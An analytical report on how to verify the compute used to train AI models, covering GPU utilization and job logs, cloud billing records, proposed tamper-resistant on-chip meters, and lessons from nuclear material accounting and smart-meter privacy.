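The driver's recent samples include utilization, which Dell's troubleshooting guide *PowerEdge* defines as the percentage of time during which at least one kernel (a program running on the GPU) was executing. Nvidia doesn't use the word to mean a share of peak operations. Each sample covers between a sixth of a second and one second, depending on the product, according to Nvidia's *NVML API Reference*.

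A chip that spends most of its time waiting for data from memory can therefore report 100% utilization while performing far fewer operations than it could. If the example fleet reported 100% throughout its run and a verifier multiplied that by peak speed, the result would be 1.94×10^26 FLOP instead of 1.17×10^26. Sampling more often wouldn't correct this error.

#### Records of programs and jobs

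Process accounting produces a kind of binned history in which each bin runs from a program's start to its end. A program that trained a model for 90 days would leave one entry, with its running time and average GPU use. The operator decides where the boundaries fall by choosing when to stop and restart the program, and doing so twice would produce three entries.

Nvidia's *Accounting Statistics* states that this feature doesn't slow the GPU, but it is off by default and switches off again whenever the driver unloads. Switching it off erases the list of programs, and an administrator can also clear the entries for finished programs. Nvidia requires administrator rights for both actions but doesn't mention requiring them to read the entries, so customers who share a machine might be able to see each other's entries.

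The entries sit in a circular buffer that holds a fixed number of programs, with new entries overwriting the oldest. The length of time it covers therefore depends on how often the operator runs programs. If it held 1,000 entries, an operator could push out the entry for a finished training run in about 17 minutes by starting one short program a second. Process accounting is also unavailable when the operator divides a GPU into separate instances for several users, which is when a verifier would most need to know which user ran what.

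DCGM gives the operator more control over time resolution. Nvidia's *Job Statistics* lists settings for the interval between updates in microseconds, how many seconds to keep the data, and the maximum number of samples. An operator could keep one reading a second for an hour, or one a minute for a year. Nvidia also offers a tool for cluster-wide monitoring that exports the readings to other systems, where the operator can store them for longer.

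Other software must notify DCGM when a job begins and ends and supply a label for the job, according to an Nvidia tutorial. The tutorial uses the job number from Slurm, a common program for scheduling work on clusters, but the label can be any short text, so an operator could label a training run "weather forecast". The operator can also delete a job's statistics at any time.

### Intel's meter for paid features

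Intel's On Demand scheme, formerly called Software Defined Silicon, let customers buy a server processor and pay later to activate some of its features. The processor checks each licence against a cryptographic key certificate before activating a feature. It can also issue a "meter certificate", which reports how much the customer has used the features.

Linux has been able to request this certificate since version 6.2. It passes the request to dedicated hardware in the processor and returns the certificate as a read-only file, so an administrator can't change the meter by writing to that file. Intel's meter is therefore closer to a secure meter than any of Nvidia's records. A seller who collected certificates on fixed dates could compare them as a verifier would compare counter snapshots.

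However, the meter tracks paid features on a general-purpose processor, not the operations of an AI chip. Customers are also unlikely to try hard to cheat it, since the most they could gain is a lower bill. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* mentions a proposed GPU licence that would resemble Intel's scheme and reduce a GPU to 1% of its normal performance once the licence expired.

### Cloud logs and bills

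A cloud company's records have an advantage over records on the chip because they link the work to a customer, who can't erase them. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, cloud companies already record the type of chips a customer uses, chip-hours, connections between chips, power draw and network traffic. They use the data to bill customers, improve their services and detect fraud.

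The cloud company's job logs also survive when a chip leaves the fleet. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) cites a study of 1,056 Nvidia GPUs at an American supercomputing centre, which replaced about 0.45% of them a year. At that rate, the example fleet would lose about 28 chips during its 90-day run, along with any totals stored only on those chips.

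A bill measures how long the customer had the chips, however, and not how much work they did. To convert one into the other, Avellar and Grunewald would have the cloud company calculate

compute = peak speed × utilization × active seconds × number of chips.

If the company can't measure utilization, it would assume a standard value or estimate the work from power use. The assumed value can decide whether a run appears to cross a threshold, even when the company knows exactly which chips the customer used and for how long. At an assumed utilization of 40%, the example run comes to 7.8×10^25 FLOP, which is below the American threshold.

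The proposed calculation checks that the hours in all of a customer's jobs match the hours billed. This would catch a job that the cloud company forgot to count, but a dishonest company could still pass the check because both figures come from its own systems. A developer that owns its data centre may have no bills. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* lists such sites, along with customers who use several cloud companies, as the main gaps in this kind of record.

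### Reports twice a year

Avellar and Grunewald suggest that cloud companies report each customer's total compute twice a year to accredited auditors or to the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces export controls. The reports would support a possible future rule limiting how much compute foreign cloud companies may sell to certain customers. In their own judgement, which isn't based on a test, the method is moderately effective, meaning that a sophisticated customer could evade it.

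A half-yearly total is a very wide bin. Suppose a customer's report for January to June gives 1.17×10^26 FLOP. The customer may have used the 25,000 chips for a 90-day training run and then returned them, or kept them for all six months and run them at about 30% of peak speed. The report would be the same in both cases, but the cloud company's log would show how many chips the customer had each day.

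The total also arrives late. If the example run began on 1 January, it would pass 10^26 FLOP on 19 March and end on 31 March. The reporting period would continue until 30 June, 103 days after the run crossed the threshold, and the company would then need time to prepare the report. By then, a regulator could examine the finished model but could not intervene during training.

Wide bins can help when a developer splits a run. If the example developer trained for three separate months between January and the end of May, one half-yearly report would include all three parts, but no 90-day window would. If the developer began in April instead, the first report would include 7.8×10^25 FLOP of training and the second 3.9×10^25. The regulator would have to add the reports together, and both totals would also include the customer's other work.

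To reduce the burden, Avellar and Grunewald would limit the audits to customers who use more than an unspecified number of GPU-hours in a quarter. If the threshold were one million, a customer at 60% utilization could do 2.16×10^24 FLOP each quarter without appearing in a report. Reaching 10^26 FLOP would take 47 such accounts in a quarter, or 12 in a year. This is why they recommend that cloud companies share customer information, as banks do to detect fraud.

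#### Alarms between reports

More frequent reports would shorten the delay, but a cloud company could also send a warning when a customer's use reaches a set level. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes such a proposal by Janet Egan and Lennart Heim, in which cloud companies would keep a running count of each customer's chip-hours and set warnings at fractions of the legal threshold, without looking at the customer's code or data.

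If a warning were set at half of the American threshold, the example run would trigger it on its 39th day, 8 February, 142 days before the half-yearly period ends. The regulator would get this warning without receiving a daily or weekly history of the customer's work. The warning would depend on the same assumption about utilization as the reports, because the company counts hours instead of operations.

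Reports and warnings work better if the company keeps the detailed logs. Avellar and Grunewald propose that companies support their reports with billing and utilization records, but they don't propose a minimum time for keeping them. If a company deleted its logs every 90 days, the January to March logs would be gone by the time the first report was due, and an auditor could no longer check when the reported work took place.

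#### Existing and abandoned reporting rules

BIS already receives regular reports about AI chips. Avellar and Grunewald mention quarterly reports from chip factories about certain customers, and half-yearly reports from data centres with special authorisation to import chips. The data centres must also keep inventory logs. These rules cover who has the chips and where they are, but don't require a count of operations.

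The Commerce Department came closer to such a requirement in 2024, when it proposed that developers report regularly on large training runs. The proposal, meant to carry out the since-rescinded Executive Order 14110, would have relied on the developers' own figures, and it doesn't appear to have become a final rule. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom have not set up any independent technical check on the compute that developers report.

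### No secure meter yet

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* sorts 20 mechanisms into four levels of readiness: currently deployable, near-term, requiring research and development, and speculative. It rates cloud records as currently deployable and on-chip compute metering as requiring research and development, meaning that metering is technically plausible but has no working prototype. The ratings come from a review of published work, so they wouldn't reflect any design a chipmaker has kept secret.

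The H100's performance counters already count operations, so counting isn't the main difficulty. Adapting these counters would be the cheapest way to build a meter, but the taxonomy rates this option weakest against a determined operator, because firmware can access the counters. It suggests using them first for domestic regulation, where cloud companies cooperate, and developing separate secure processors for treaties between states.

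Another design would spread thousands of small security circuits across the chip. Each would hold an allowance that shrinks as the chip works, and would disable part of the chip when the allowance ran out. Each circuit needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would use about 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion. The allowance works like a lifetime counter that counts down, and a regulator could take a snapshot of it at each renewal.

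The taxonomy cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip mechanisms, and another four years to get enough of the new chips into use. If the firms had started when the taxonomy appeared in April 2026, secure meters would become widespread between late 2031 and early 2034. Until then, a verifier would have to rely on cloud logs or on readings that operators can alter.

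No AI chip on the market appears to have a secure usage meter, and no chipmaker appears to have promised one. Nvidia's nearest product is a service that it presents as a way for operators to track the performance, temperature and power use of their GPU fleets. TechSpot reports that a program in each data centre sends readings and usage summaries to Nvidia's cloud, which would put a copy outside the operator's direct control. But the customer manages that program and can choose not to use the service.

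American lawmakers have focused on where chips are. The Chip Security Act, which passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously in March 2026, would require exported AI chips to have a way to verify their location. A second bill, the Remote Access Security Act, would let BIS regulate foreign customers' access to advanced chips through the cloud. As Avellar and Grunewald describe them, neither bill would require a chip to count its operations. Nvidia is also developing location verification, which estimates a chip's position from how quickly it responds to a server. Even daily location checks would not show whether a chip had been idle or training a model.

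## The cost of storing finer records

A chipmaker that built a secure meter would have to decide how much memory to give it, and what kind. Even a detailed history needs little space. It is harder to keep the record intact through power cuts, years of rewriting and attempts by the chip's owner to alter it. The estimates below use published ratings for ordinary memory and security chips.

### From one counter to millions of bins

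Computers commonly store whole numbers in 64 bits, which allows values up to about 1.8×10^19. If a counter recorded every operation, a chip running at 10^15 FLOP per second would reach that limit in 5.1 hours. The counter would then start again from zero, and a verifier who read it once a day couldn't tell how many times it had restarted. Five years at full speed come to 1.58×10^23 FLOP, which takes 78 bits to store.

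A simple remedy is to count in larger units. If the chip counts in units of 2^30 FLOP, or about a microsecond of work, a 48-bit counter can hold five years of compute, and a 64-bit counter would not overflow for more than 600,000 years.

A bin can be smaller than the lifetime counter because it holds the work of only one interval. If the chip counts in units of 2^40 FLOP, about a millisecond of work, even a month-long bin fits in 4 bytes. The chip should carry any remainder into the next bin so that rounding errors don't add up. The table shows how much space five years of 4-byte bins would take.

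| Bin width | Bins in five years | One chip | Example fleet of 25,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 1,826 | 7.3 KB | 183 MB |
| Hour | 43,824 | 175 KB | 4.4 GB |
| Minute | 2.6 million | 10.5 MB | 263 GB |
| Second | 158 million | 631 MB | 15.8 TB |

Counter snapshots take 50% more space than bins, because each contains the whole 48-bit total. Renesas' *AT25SF128A Datasheet* (2024) describes an ordinary flash memory chip, which keeps its contents without power and holds about 16.8 MB. One such chip could store five years of one-minute bins, but storing five years of one-second bins would take 38 chips.

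### Signing the record

A verifier also needs to know that a record came from a particular chip and that nobody has changed it since. The chip can prove this by adding a digital signature, made with a secret key that never leaves the chip. A signature is much larger than a bin. With ECDSA, a widely used method, it takes 64 bytes on the common P-256 curve. Quantum computers could one day break ECDSA, so the US standards agency NIST adopted a replacement, ML-DSA, in 2024 (FIPS 204). Its smallest signature takes 2,420 bytes. Caliptra, an open security design for data-centre chips from the industry group CHIPS Alliance, already reserves fuses for both kinds of key.

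Signing every bin separately would therefore cost far more space than the bins themselves. The chip could instead chain the bins together with hashes. It would combine each new bin w(i) with the previous hash and hash the result:

h(i) = hash(h(i−1), w(i)).

Changing an old bin would change every later hash. The chip therefore needs to protect only the latest hash, which takes 32 bytes, and can sign it when a verifier asks. The operator can keep the bins on an ordinary disk.

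| Five years of hourly bins | With ECDSA | With ML-DSA |
|---|---|---|
| A signature on every bin | 3.0 MB | 106 MB |
| A hash chain and one signature | 175 KB | 178 KB |

The Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip in many PCs and servers, can already keep a chain like this. TCG's *Trusted Platform Module Library Part 1* (2019), the industry specification for TPMs, calls the memory slot that holds the latest hash an extend index.

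To check a hash chain from its beginning, the verifier has to see every bin, even if only a few weeks are in question. A hash tree avoids this. The chip hashes the bins in pairs, then hashes those results in pairs, and continues until one hash remains. The operator can then reveal a single hourly bin along with the 16 hashes (512 bytes) that link it to the signed final hash. If the operator loses the bins, neither method can restore them, but the verifier will know that they are missing.

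### Surviving a power cut

Memory fast enough to keep up with a running counter loses its contents when the power goes off. Flash keeps its contents, but it is slow to write and wears out. O'Gara and colleagues suggest a compromise in which the chip counts in fast memory and copies the total to flash at regular intervals, such as hourly.

If a chip relied only on an hourly backup of its count, an operator could cut the power 59 minutes after each backup and erase the record of those 59 minutes. Restarting a training run takes time, but the operator could still hide much of the work this way.

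A capacitor can close the loophole by storing enough charge for one last backup. It needs to supply power only briefly if the flash has a blank page ready. For one of Microchip's flash chips, *DC Characteristics* lists a maximum of 2 milliseconds to write a page and 300 milliseconds to erase a sector, the smallest area the chip can erase. Memory with this kind of backup is already on sale. Cypress Semiconductor's *256-Kbit (32K × 8) Serial (SPI) nvSRAM* (2018) describes a 32 KB product that copies its contents to permanent storage when the power drops. According to Infineon, a brief power failure can't interrupt the copying if the capacitor meets the specification. An operator might therefore try to damage the capacitor.

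A counter can handle a sudden power cut by rounding up. TCG describes a counter that runs in fast memory and saves its value to permanent memory after a fixed number of increments. If the power fails without warning, the counter restarts at the highest value it could have reached before the next save, so it may read too high but never too low. An AI chip's meter might save its total every 2^62 FLOP, or 77 minutes at full speed. A power cut would then add at most 4.6×10^18 FLOP to that total. If the whole example fleet lost power, the error would be at most 1.2×10^23 FLOP, about 0.1% of the 90-day run.

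Because power cuts can only make the meter overcount, an operator can't use them to hide work directly. But in compute accounting, the added operations would look like unexplained work, and a dishonest operator could blame power cuts for work that the chips really did. TPMs include the number of restarts in their signed statements. If the meter did the same, the verifier could calculate how much of the unexplained work might be due to power cuts.

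The two methods could work together. The capacitor would normally save the exact total, and the chip would round up only when it found that the last save had failed. An operator who removed the capacitor would then only increase the recorded total.

The small security circuits that would hold a shrinking compute allowance don't need to retain data when the power is cut. In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025), the allowance starts at zero every time the chip powers on, so the operator loses whatever was left and needs a new licence. The licence issuer could keep the history instead. If each licence allowed 10^20 FLOP, a chip at 60% utilization would need one about every two days, and the licence dates would show roughly when it did the work.

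### How often flash can be rewritten

Each erasure wears flash slightly. Renesas rates its chip for 100,000 erase-and-write cycles, and Micron's *NOR Flash Cycling Endurance and Data Retention* (2017) gives the same figure for Micron's products. Even if the chip always overwrites the same place, hourly backups over five years use 43,824 cycles, or 44% of that rating. Backups to the same place every minute would use up the rating in 69 days, and backups every second would do so in 28 hours.

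Some memory wears out much sooner. Infineon's *1 Gb (128 MB) serial NOR flash* (2026) specifies only 1,000 cycles at 125 °C, which hourly overwriting would exhaust in 42 days. That product is built for military temperatures and radiation, but its rating is a reason not to assume that memory near a hot AI chip will last 100,000 cycles. Counters in existing security hardware are also limited. *CRISP* (2024) lists about 1.05 million writes, each taking 80 to 250 milliseconds, for the counters in Intel's SGX, a system of secure enclaves. One write a minute would exhaust such a counter in two years.

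The chip can avoid most of this wear by adding each new entry after the last one instead of overwriting it. If a sector holds 4 KB, it has room for 512 readings of 8 bytes. Five years of hourly readings would require only 86 erasures, few enough even for memory rated at 1,000 cycles. Readings every minute would require about 5,100 erasures. Readings every second would require about 308,000, so the chip would have to spread them over at least four sectors to keep each one within a rating of 100,000 cycles.

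These calculations assume that the meter has a few sectors of protected memory to itself. O'Gara and colleagues want only one designated component to be able to read or write it. They say the storage that chips already use for their settings nearly meets the requirements, but a meter needs stricter security and more frequent rewriting. One possible design puts ordinary flash in a secure enclosure and filters its power supply, because attackers can cause errors by disturbing the voltage. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes how a well-timed disturbance can make a chip accept unauthorised firmware.

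If the flash is outside the enclosure, the operator could copy its contents in January and restore them in June, erasing five months of work from the record. A signature doesn't prevent this, because the January record was genuine. The chip needs a value that can't be returned to an earlier state, such as the latest hash in a chain or a count of updates, to compare with the restored copy. Intel has published requirements for such counters in flash. Winbond sells flash with four of them and lists AI servers among its uses. Winbond's counters sign their values with a secret key that the checker must also have, so anyone who can check a value could also forge one. Rival states would need signatures they can check without the secret key.

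Fuses are harder to reverse because a chip burns them permanently. O'Gara and colleagues consider them practical only for rare events, such as activating a licence. CHIPS Alliance's *Security Version Number (SVN) Anti-Rollback Specification* uses them to stop a chip from returning to old firmware. Each increase in the version number burns one more fuse, so an interrupted burn can't lower the number. The specification recommends three copies of each fuse in case one fails. An hourly history over five years would need 43,824 fuses, even without copies. Burning one fuse for every 10^21 FLOP would take 158 fuses for five years at full speed, or 474 with the copies. An operator who managed to reset the flash could then hide less than 10^21 FLOP per chip. Across the example fleet, that could still add up to 2.5×10^25 FLOP, about a fifth of the run.

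### Keeping time

A calendar bin needs a clock the operator can't alter. O'Gara and colleagues distinguish a clock that keeps real time from one that measures only the time since the chip last started. Ordinary inaccuracy is a small problem, since a quartz crystal that drifts by 20 parts per million would be wrong by 53 minutes after five years. Deliberate interference is more serious, because an operator might slow or speed up the clock by changing the temperature or the power supply. O'Gara and colleagues suggest designs that would correct for temperature and pressure, and could delete the chip's secret keys if a sensor detected something abnormal.

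The clock must also keep running when the chip is off. Suppose the example fleet's clocks stop while the chips spend 13 days in storage just before the 90-day run. The chips would then date all their work 13 days too early, which is enough to hide that the run passed 10^26 FLOP. A battery inside the secure enclosure could keep the clock running during restarts, shipping and storage, but it would be one more part to protect.

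Counter snapshots don't need a clock on the chip. The verifier sends a fresh random number, called a nonce, and the chip signs it together with its lifetime total. Since the operator couldn't have known the nonce in advance, the chip must have signed after the verifier sent the nonce and before the reply arrived. If all replies arrive within ten seconds, the fleet can have done at most 2.5×10^20 FLOP in that time. The operator can delay the replies, but the verifier will see the delay and can allow for it.

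According to TCG, TPMs already accept a nonce in their signed statements for this purpose. But the verifier must contact every chip on every date. A site without an outside connection would need an inspector to carry the nonces in and the replies out.

The methods can also be combined. A chip could use its own clock to sort work into bins, and the verifier could compare that clock with the real time at each contact. A false clock could cause work to be recorded in the wrong hour between two contacts, but the snapshots taken at those contacts would still determine the total. With daily contact, the operator could misdate work by at most a day.

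### A layered record

A chip doesn't have to keep the same detail forever. It could store recent work by the hour and older work by the day or month, as in this example:

| Layer | Entries | Space |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly bins for 90 days | 2,160 | 8,640 bytes |
| Daily bins for two years | 730 | 2,920 bytes |
| Monthly bins for five years | 60 | 240 bytes |
| Lifetime total | 1 | 8 bytes |
| Total | 2,951 | 11,808 bytes |

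The whole record takes about 12 KB, a fifteenth of the space that five years of hourly bins would need. It would fit in the 32 KB memory that Cypress Semiconductor describes, with room for hashes and signatures. At the end of each day, the chip would add up 24 hourly bins to make a daily one, and at the end of each month it would add up the daily bins to make a monthly one. The newest hourly bin would replace the one from 90 days earlier, so the chip would rewrite each memory location only about 20 times in five years. The layers overlap, which takes less than 500 bytes and lets the verifier check one against another.

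Merging preserves the total but permanently removes the timing within the new bin. After 90 days, the verifier can no longer separate two customers who used the chip on the same day, or match a job that ended in the afternoon to the hours it took. Compute accounting should therefore happen while the hourly bins still exist. After two years, only monthly bins are left, and they are too wide to guarantee that the verifier can prove the example run passed 10^26 FLOP. They could also hide the 30-day pauses in the split run.

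The chip could give the operator a signed copy of the hourly bins before merging them. For the example fleet, five years of these copies would take 4.4 GB, which fits on a memory stick. The operator might later claim to have lost the copies, but the verifier would still have the merged bins.

The monthly layer saves so little space that the saving hardly justifies it. Weekly bins for five years would add only 0.8 KB and would be narrow enough to prove that the example run crossed the threshold. Daily bins for all five years would bring the whole record to 16 KB. A better reason to merge bins is that wide ones reveal less about customers, but merging protects that information only if nobody has kept a copy of the narrow bins.

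## Evidence from nuclear accounts and electricity meters

Two older fields have had to decide how finely to divide a record in time. Nuclear inspectors asked whether checking a plant's stock more often would catch more theft. Researchers studying household electricity meters asked what shorter reading intervals reveal about the occupants. Neither group studied chips, so their results need some adjustment to apply here.

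### How nuclear accounts work

Shavit compares AI chips to uranium centrifuges. The same machines can make fuel for power stations or, if they run for longer in a different arrangement, material for bombs. Looking at the equipment is therefore not enough, and inspectors also keep accounts of the material. They take the stock measured at the start of a period, add what came in, subtract what went out, and compare the result with the stock measured at the end:

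MUF = starting stock + deliveries − shipments − closing stock.

MUF stands for "material unaccounted for". It would be zero if nobody had removed anything and every measurement were exact. Real measurements have errors, so the inspector sets an alarm level and investigates only if MUF exceeds it. A lower level lets the inspector detect smaller thefts but causes more false alarms.

Inspectors worry about two ways of stealing nuclear material. In an abrupt diversion, the thief takes a large amount within one accounting period. In a protracted diversion, the thief takes a little at a time, so that each period's loss looks like measurement error. The IAEA also has timeliness goals, which limit how long a diversion may go unnoticed, based on how quickly somebody could turn the material into a weapon. The goal is about one month for plutonium or highly enriched uranium that has not been in a reactor,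 three months if it has, and a year for material such as low-enriched uranium that would need much more processing.

### One balance or twelve

Monthly balances, which a one-month goal seems to call for, can lower the chance of detecting a theft. *Game Theoretical Treatment of Material Accountability Problems* (Avenhaus and Frick, 1974) proved that a single balance for the whole year always has a better chance of detecting the theft than several shorter ones. The proof assumes that the inspector tests each period separately and keeps the overall chance of a false alarm fixed, while the thief divides the theft between periods in the way that is hardest to detect.

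Avenhaus and Jaech extended the result in 1981 to any way of combining the balances. Avenhaus (1982), in *Analysis of Decision Procedures for a Sequence of Inventory Periods*, gives the theorem and a proof. It assumes that the errors follow a normal distribution with known variances and correlations, and that the thief takes a total of M, divided between the periods in any way. Among all tests with the same false-alarm probability, the one with the highest guaranteed chance of detection adds up the balances and ignores the stocktaking in between. Its chance of detection is

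Φ(M/s − z),

where s is the standard deviation of the summed balances, z is 1.645 for a false-alarm probability of 5%, and Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. "Guaranteed" means the chance against the cleverest division of the theft. An inspector who knew how the thief had divided it could do better by giving some periods more weight.

Suppose a plant draws up 12 monthly balances with independent errors, each with a standard deviation of σ, and a thief takes 6σ over the year. The errors partly cancel in the yearly sum, so its standard deviation is √12·σ, or about 3.5σ. The chance of detection is Φ(6/3.46 − 1.645), or 53%, whether the thief takes everything in March or a little each month.

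If the inspector tests each month separately, each test can have a false-alarm probability of only 0.43% to keep the probability over all 12 tests at 5%. The alarm level for each month is then 2.63σ. A thief who takes 0.5σ a month will rarely set off an alarm, but one who takes all 6σ in a single month almost certainly will.

| Months over which the thief spreads the 6σ | Yearly sum | Monthly tests |
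|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53% | Over 99% |
| 2 | 53% | 88% |
| 3 | 53% | 62% |
| 4 | 53% | 44% |
| 6 | 53% | 29% |
| 12 | 53% | 18% |

Monthly tests are better than the yearly sum if the theft takes three months or less, and worse if it takes four or more. The theorem favours the yearly sum because a careful thief would choose the schedule in the bottom row.

But the yearly sum can't raise an alarm until December. Avenhaus and Frick calculated how long detection would take in a realistic case and found that more frequent balances shortened the expected time at first, then lengthened it, because each test became less likely to detect a theft. They suggest that inspectors decide on the lowest acceptable chance of detection, then schedule as many balances as it allows. In the example, two half-yearly tests would catch the evenly spread theft 41% of the time, and four quarterly tests would catch it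 30% of the time. An inspector who required at least a 40% chance could therefore schedule two balances a year.

The theorem is about how to test the balances, not how finely to record them. An inspector with 12 monthly balances can still add them up to test the yearly total, but can't recover the monthly balances from the total alone. The inspector can also run both tests and split the allowed chance of a false alarm between them. If the yearly sum and the monthly tests each have a 2.5% chance of a false alarm, the inspector still has at least a 41% chance of catching the evenly spread theft and a 99% chance of catching the abrupt one. Avenhaus, Beedgen and Sellinschegg (1985), in *Test Procedures to Detect a Loss of Material*, warn against using many tests at once, because there would be too many false alarms unless each test required stronger evidence before raising an alarm.

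### When the same error repeats

Assuming that errors are independent is optimistic. If a scale reads 1% too high in January, it will probably do the same in February, and adding up the months won't cancel the error. Avenhaus and colleagues calculated the effect for a model plant designed to reprocess 1,000 tonnes of spent fuel a year, with a balance every five working days. The standard deviation of one balance was 4 kg of plutonium, and the IAEA treats 8 kg as roughly enough for one bomb. For the sum of 60 balances, covering about a year and a half, the standard deviation was 154 kg without recalibration of the instruments and 21 kg with recalibration after every balance.

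They then compared tests for detecting a theft of 50 kg from the plant with uncalibrated instruments. One test used the running total of the balances. Another corrected each balance for the error estimated from earlier balances, then added up the corrected figures. Both had an overall false-alarm probability of 5%.

| How the 50 kg left the plant | Running total | Corrected balances |
|---|---|---|
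| Almost evenly over 60 periods | 8.5% | 5.3% |
| In two bursts of six periods each | 9.4% | 99.9% |

Neither test is likely to detect the slow theft, because a steady loss looks the same as the error from a badly calibrated scale. Even the best possible test would catch it only 9.3% of the time. The corrected balances reveal the bursts because a constant error can't explain a sudden change. When the first burst began in the tenth period, the alarm came on average in the fourteenth, about 20 working days later.

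### What carries over to chips

A chip's counter has almost none of this measurement error, even after a power cut. The uncertainty is instead in how many operations the declared jobs needed.

Errors in the declared jobs are likely to repeat. If a developer's software recalculates more intermediate results than the verifier allowed for, it will probably do the same next month. Suppose the verifier's estimate of the declared work has a standard deviation of 5% of the fleet's monthly total, or 1.9×10^24 FLOP a month for the example fleet of 25,000 chips. The table shows how large a hidden run must be to be detectable from the yearly sum 95% of the time, with a 5% chance of a false alarm.

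| Error in the declared jobs | 25,000 chips | 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| A new, independent error each month | 2.2×10^25 FLOP | 8.9×10^25 FLOP |
| The same error every month | 7.7×10^25 FLOP | 3.1×10^26 FLOP |

If the errors are independent, a verifier could probably detect a hidden run at the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP from the yearly account of either fleet. If the same error repeats, a run three times the threshold could go undetected in the larger fleet. The 5% is only an illustration, but the comparison suggests that a verifier would gain more from checking how much the developer's software recalculates than from reading the counter more often. This check would serve the same purpose as recalibration in the plutonium plant.

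Dates would still help detect a run hidden in a short burst. If the unexplained share of a fleet's work rose from 5% to 30% in one month, a constant error in the estimate couldn't explain the rise. The evidence would be weaker than in a plutonium plant, though, because a developer who starts a different kind of job may have a legitimate need for a different allowance.

Measuring a nuclear plant's stock takes effort and may interrupt production, while reading a chip's counter takes a fraction of a second. A verifier therefore doesn't have to choose between a long account and frequent readings to save money. For chips, the timeliness goals should instead be based on the time a developer needs to finish a model.

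The analysis in both fields depends on the recorded figures being genuine. Avenhaus and colleagues leave it to other inspections to find forgeries in the plant's figures, and an account of compute likewise depends on a secure meter.

### What electricity meters reveal

Extra readings do no harm in nuclear accounting as long as the inspector tests them sensibly, but extra readings from an electricity meter can harm the household. *Two Is Not Enough* (2017), a study of adding up smart-meter readings across households, points out that criminals with access to the readings could predict when a house will be empty. An energy supplier could also tell advertisers it works with which appliances a family owns.

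How short the interval must be depends on what the observer wants to find. Eibl and Engel (2015), in *Influence of Data Granularity on Smart Meter Privacy*, studied software that recognises appliances by the sudden changes in power when they switch on and off. They found that detection declines once the interval between readings exceeds half the time the appliance is on. By that rule, a kettle that boils for three minutes would become harder to detect with readings more than 90 seconds apart, and an oven that is on for an hour would become harder to detect with readings more than 30 minutes apart.

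As with pauses in the split run, if the interval between meter readings is at most half the appliance's running time, the appliance will be on for the whole of at least one interval.

Longer intervals between meter readings hide which appliances a home is using but may still reveal facts about the household. *The Impact of Temporal Granularity on Socio-Demographic Inference from Household Load Profiles* (Radovanovic, Schirl and colleagues, 2026) used a year of readings from suburban homes in Upper Austria, keeping the 1,208 of 1,589 households whose records were complete enough. The researchers tested whether a classifier could use one week of a home's readings to answer eight yes-or-no questions, such as whether more than two people lived there or whether the home had a swimming pool. They repeated the test with intervals from 15 minutes to seven days, adding up the readings to make the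 longer ones.

A score of 0 means random guessing and 1 means perfect answers. The score for whether more than two people lived in the home was 0.57 with 15-minute readings and 0.54 with hourly ones. Most scores fell considerably between two-hourly and daily readings, but hardly changed between daily and weekly ones. For three attributes, including whether the home was larger than 100 square metres, the score fell from about 0.65 with 15-minute readings to about 0.36 at the coarsest resolutions. With weekly readings, the classifier had only the week's total, but it still did better than guessing on some questions.

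Lengthening the recording interval from 15 minutes to an hour, or from a day to a week, therefore protected these households very little. Most of the gain in privacy came from hiding how electricity use varied within the day. Dwelling size could still be partly inferred because it affects total use, while recognising a swimming pool depended more on the timing of use.

#### Where lawmakers drew the line

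Radovanovic and colleagues note that European Union rules require electricity meters to record at least every 15 minutes. Other rules can limit which readings a supplier may collect. Under Britain's original privacy rules for smart meters, a supplier could take one reading a day unless the household objected, but needed the household's consent to take half-hourly readings. A household could also limit the supplier to monthly readings.

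The city-owned electricity utility in Naperville, Illinois, replaced monthly meter readings with readings every 15 minutes. Residents sued, and in 2018 the Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit ruled that collecting these readings was a search under the Fourth Amendment, because they reveal what happens inside a home. The court still found the search reasonable, since the city wanted to modernise its grid and wasn't looking for evidence of crimes. The judges added that their conclusion could change if the city took readings more often or gave the police easier access to them.

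### A data-centre customer compared with a household

A household's habits mostly repeat every day, so daily totals hide much of their detail, but a training run lasts for weeks or months. By Eibl and Engel's rule, an observer would begin to lose sight of the 90-day example run only if the bins were wider than 45 days. But a verifier needs bins of at most 7.7 days to guarantee proof that the run passed 10^26 FLOP. Wider bins can't satisfy both the developer and the verifier, because the verifier needs to know when the run started and ended, which the developer wants to hide.

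Weekly totals for the fleet would show a competitor roughly when the run began and ended, which would help it predict when to expect a new model. They would also show the run's total of 1.17×10^26 FLOP. Shavit's projected trillion-parameter model would take about the same amount, so the competitor could guess the new model's size too.

Daily totals would also reveal the customer's product launches. If a developer rents chips to serve a chatbot, a jump in their daily work might mean a new version is popular, and a slow decline might mean users are leaving. Investors would like to know either before the company publishes its results. Hourly totals would also reveal outages. A two-hour failure of the whole fleet lowers the day's total by only 8%, which might pass for a quiet day, but it leaves at least one hourly bin empty.

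These are inferences from how data centres work. Nobody appears to have repeated the Austrian experiment with records from AI chips, and the plateaus would probably fall at different intervals. Unlike a family, a company mainly wants to protect trade secrets, and it may accept some monitoring as a condition of doing business. Individuals still have a stake. O'Gara and colleagues warn that governments could use monitoring hardware for surveillance and to suppress legitimate activity, and they call for rules on how third parties may obtain the information and act on it.

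### Ways to limit exposure

If the bins have to be narrow, the alternative is to restrict who sees them, when, and in what form.

#### Releasing the record later

A training schedule is most sensitive before the model comes out. If the operator handed over each week's bins 90 days late, both the verifier and any competitor who obtained them would learn of the example run only after it had ended. The run passes 10^26 FLOP on its 78th day, but the verifier would not find out until about the 168th. Delay therefore suits checks on past compliance but not a rule that lets a regulator intervene during training.

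To stop the operator from rewriting the record during the delay, the chip can publish a hash of each bin immediately and the number itself later. The hash must include a secret random value as well as the bin. Otherwise an ordinary computer could find the number within minutes by hashing every possible value, since a 4-byte bin has only about 4.3 billion.

#### Adding up many chips

Totals for a whole data centre protect small customers well. Suppose 100 customers use 1,000 chips each, and each customer's daily work varies independently by about 20%. The site's total then varies by about 2%. If one customer stopped work, the total would fall by only 1%, which nobody could distinguish from normal variation.

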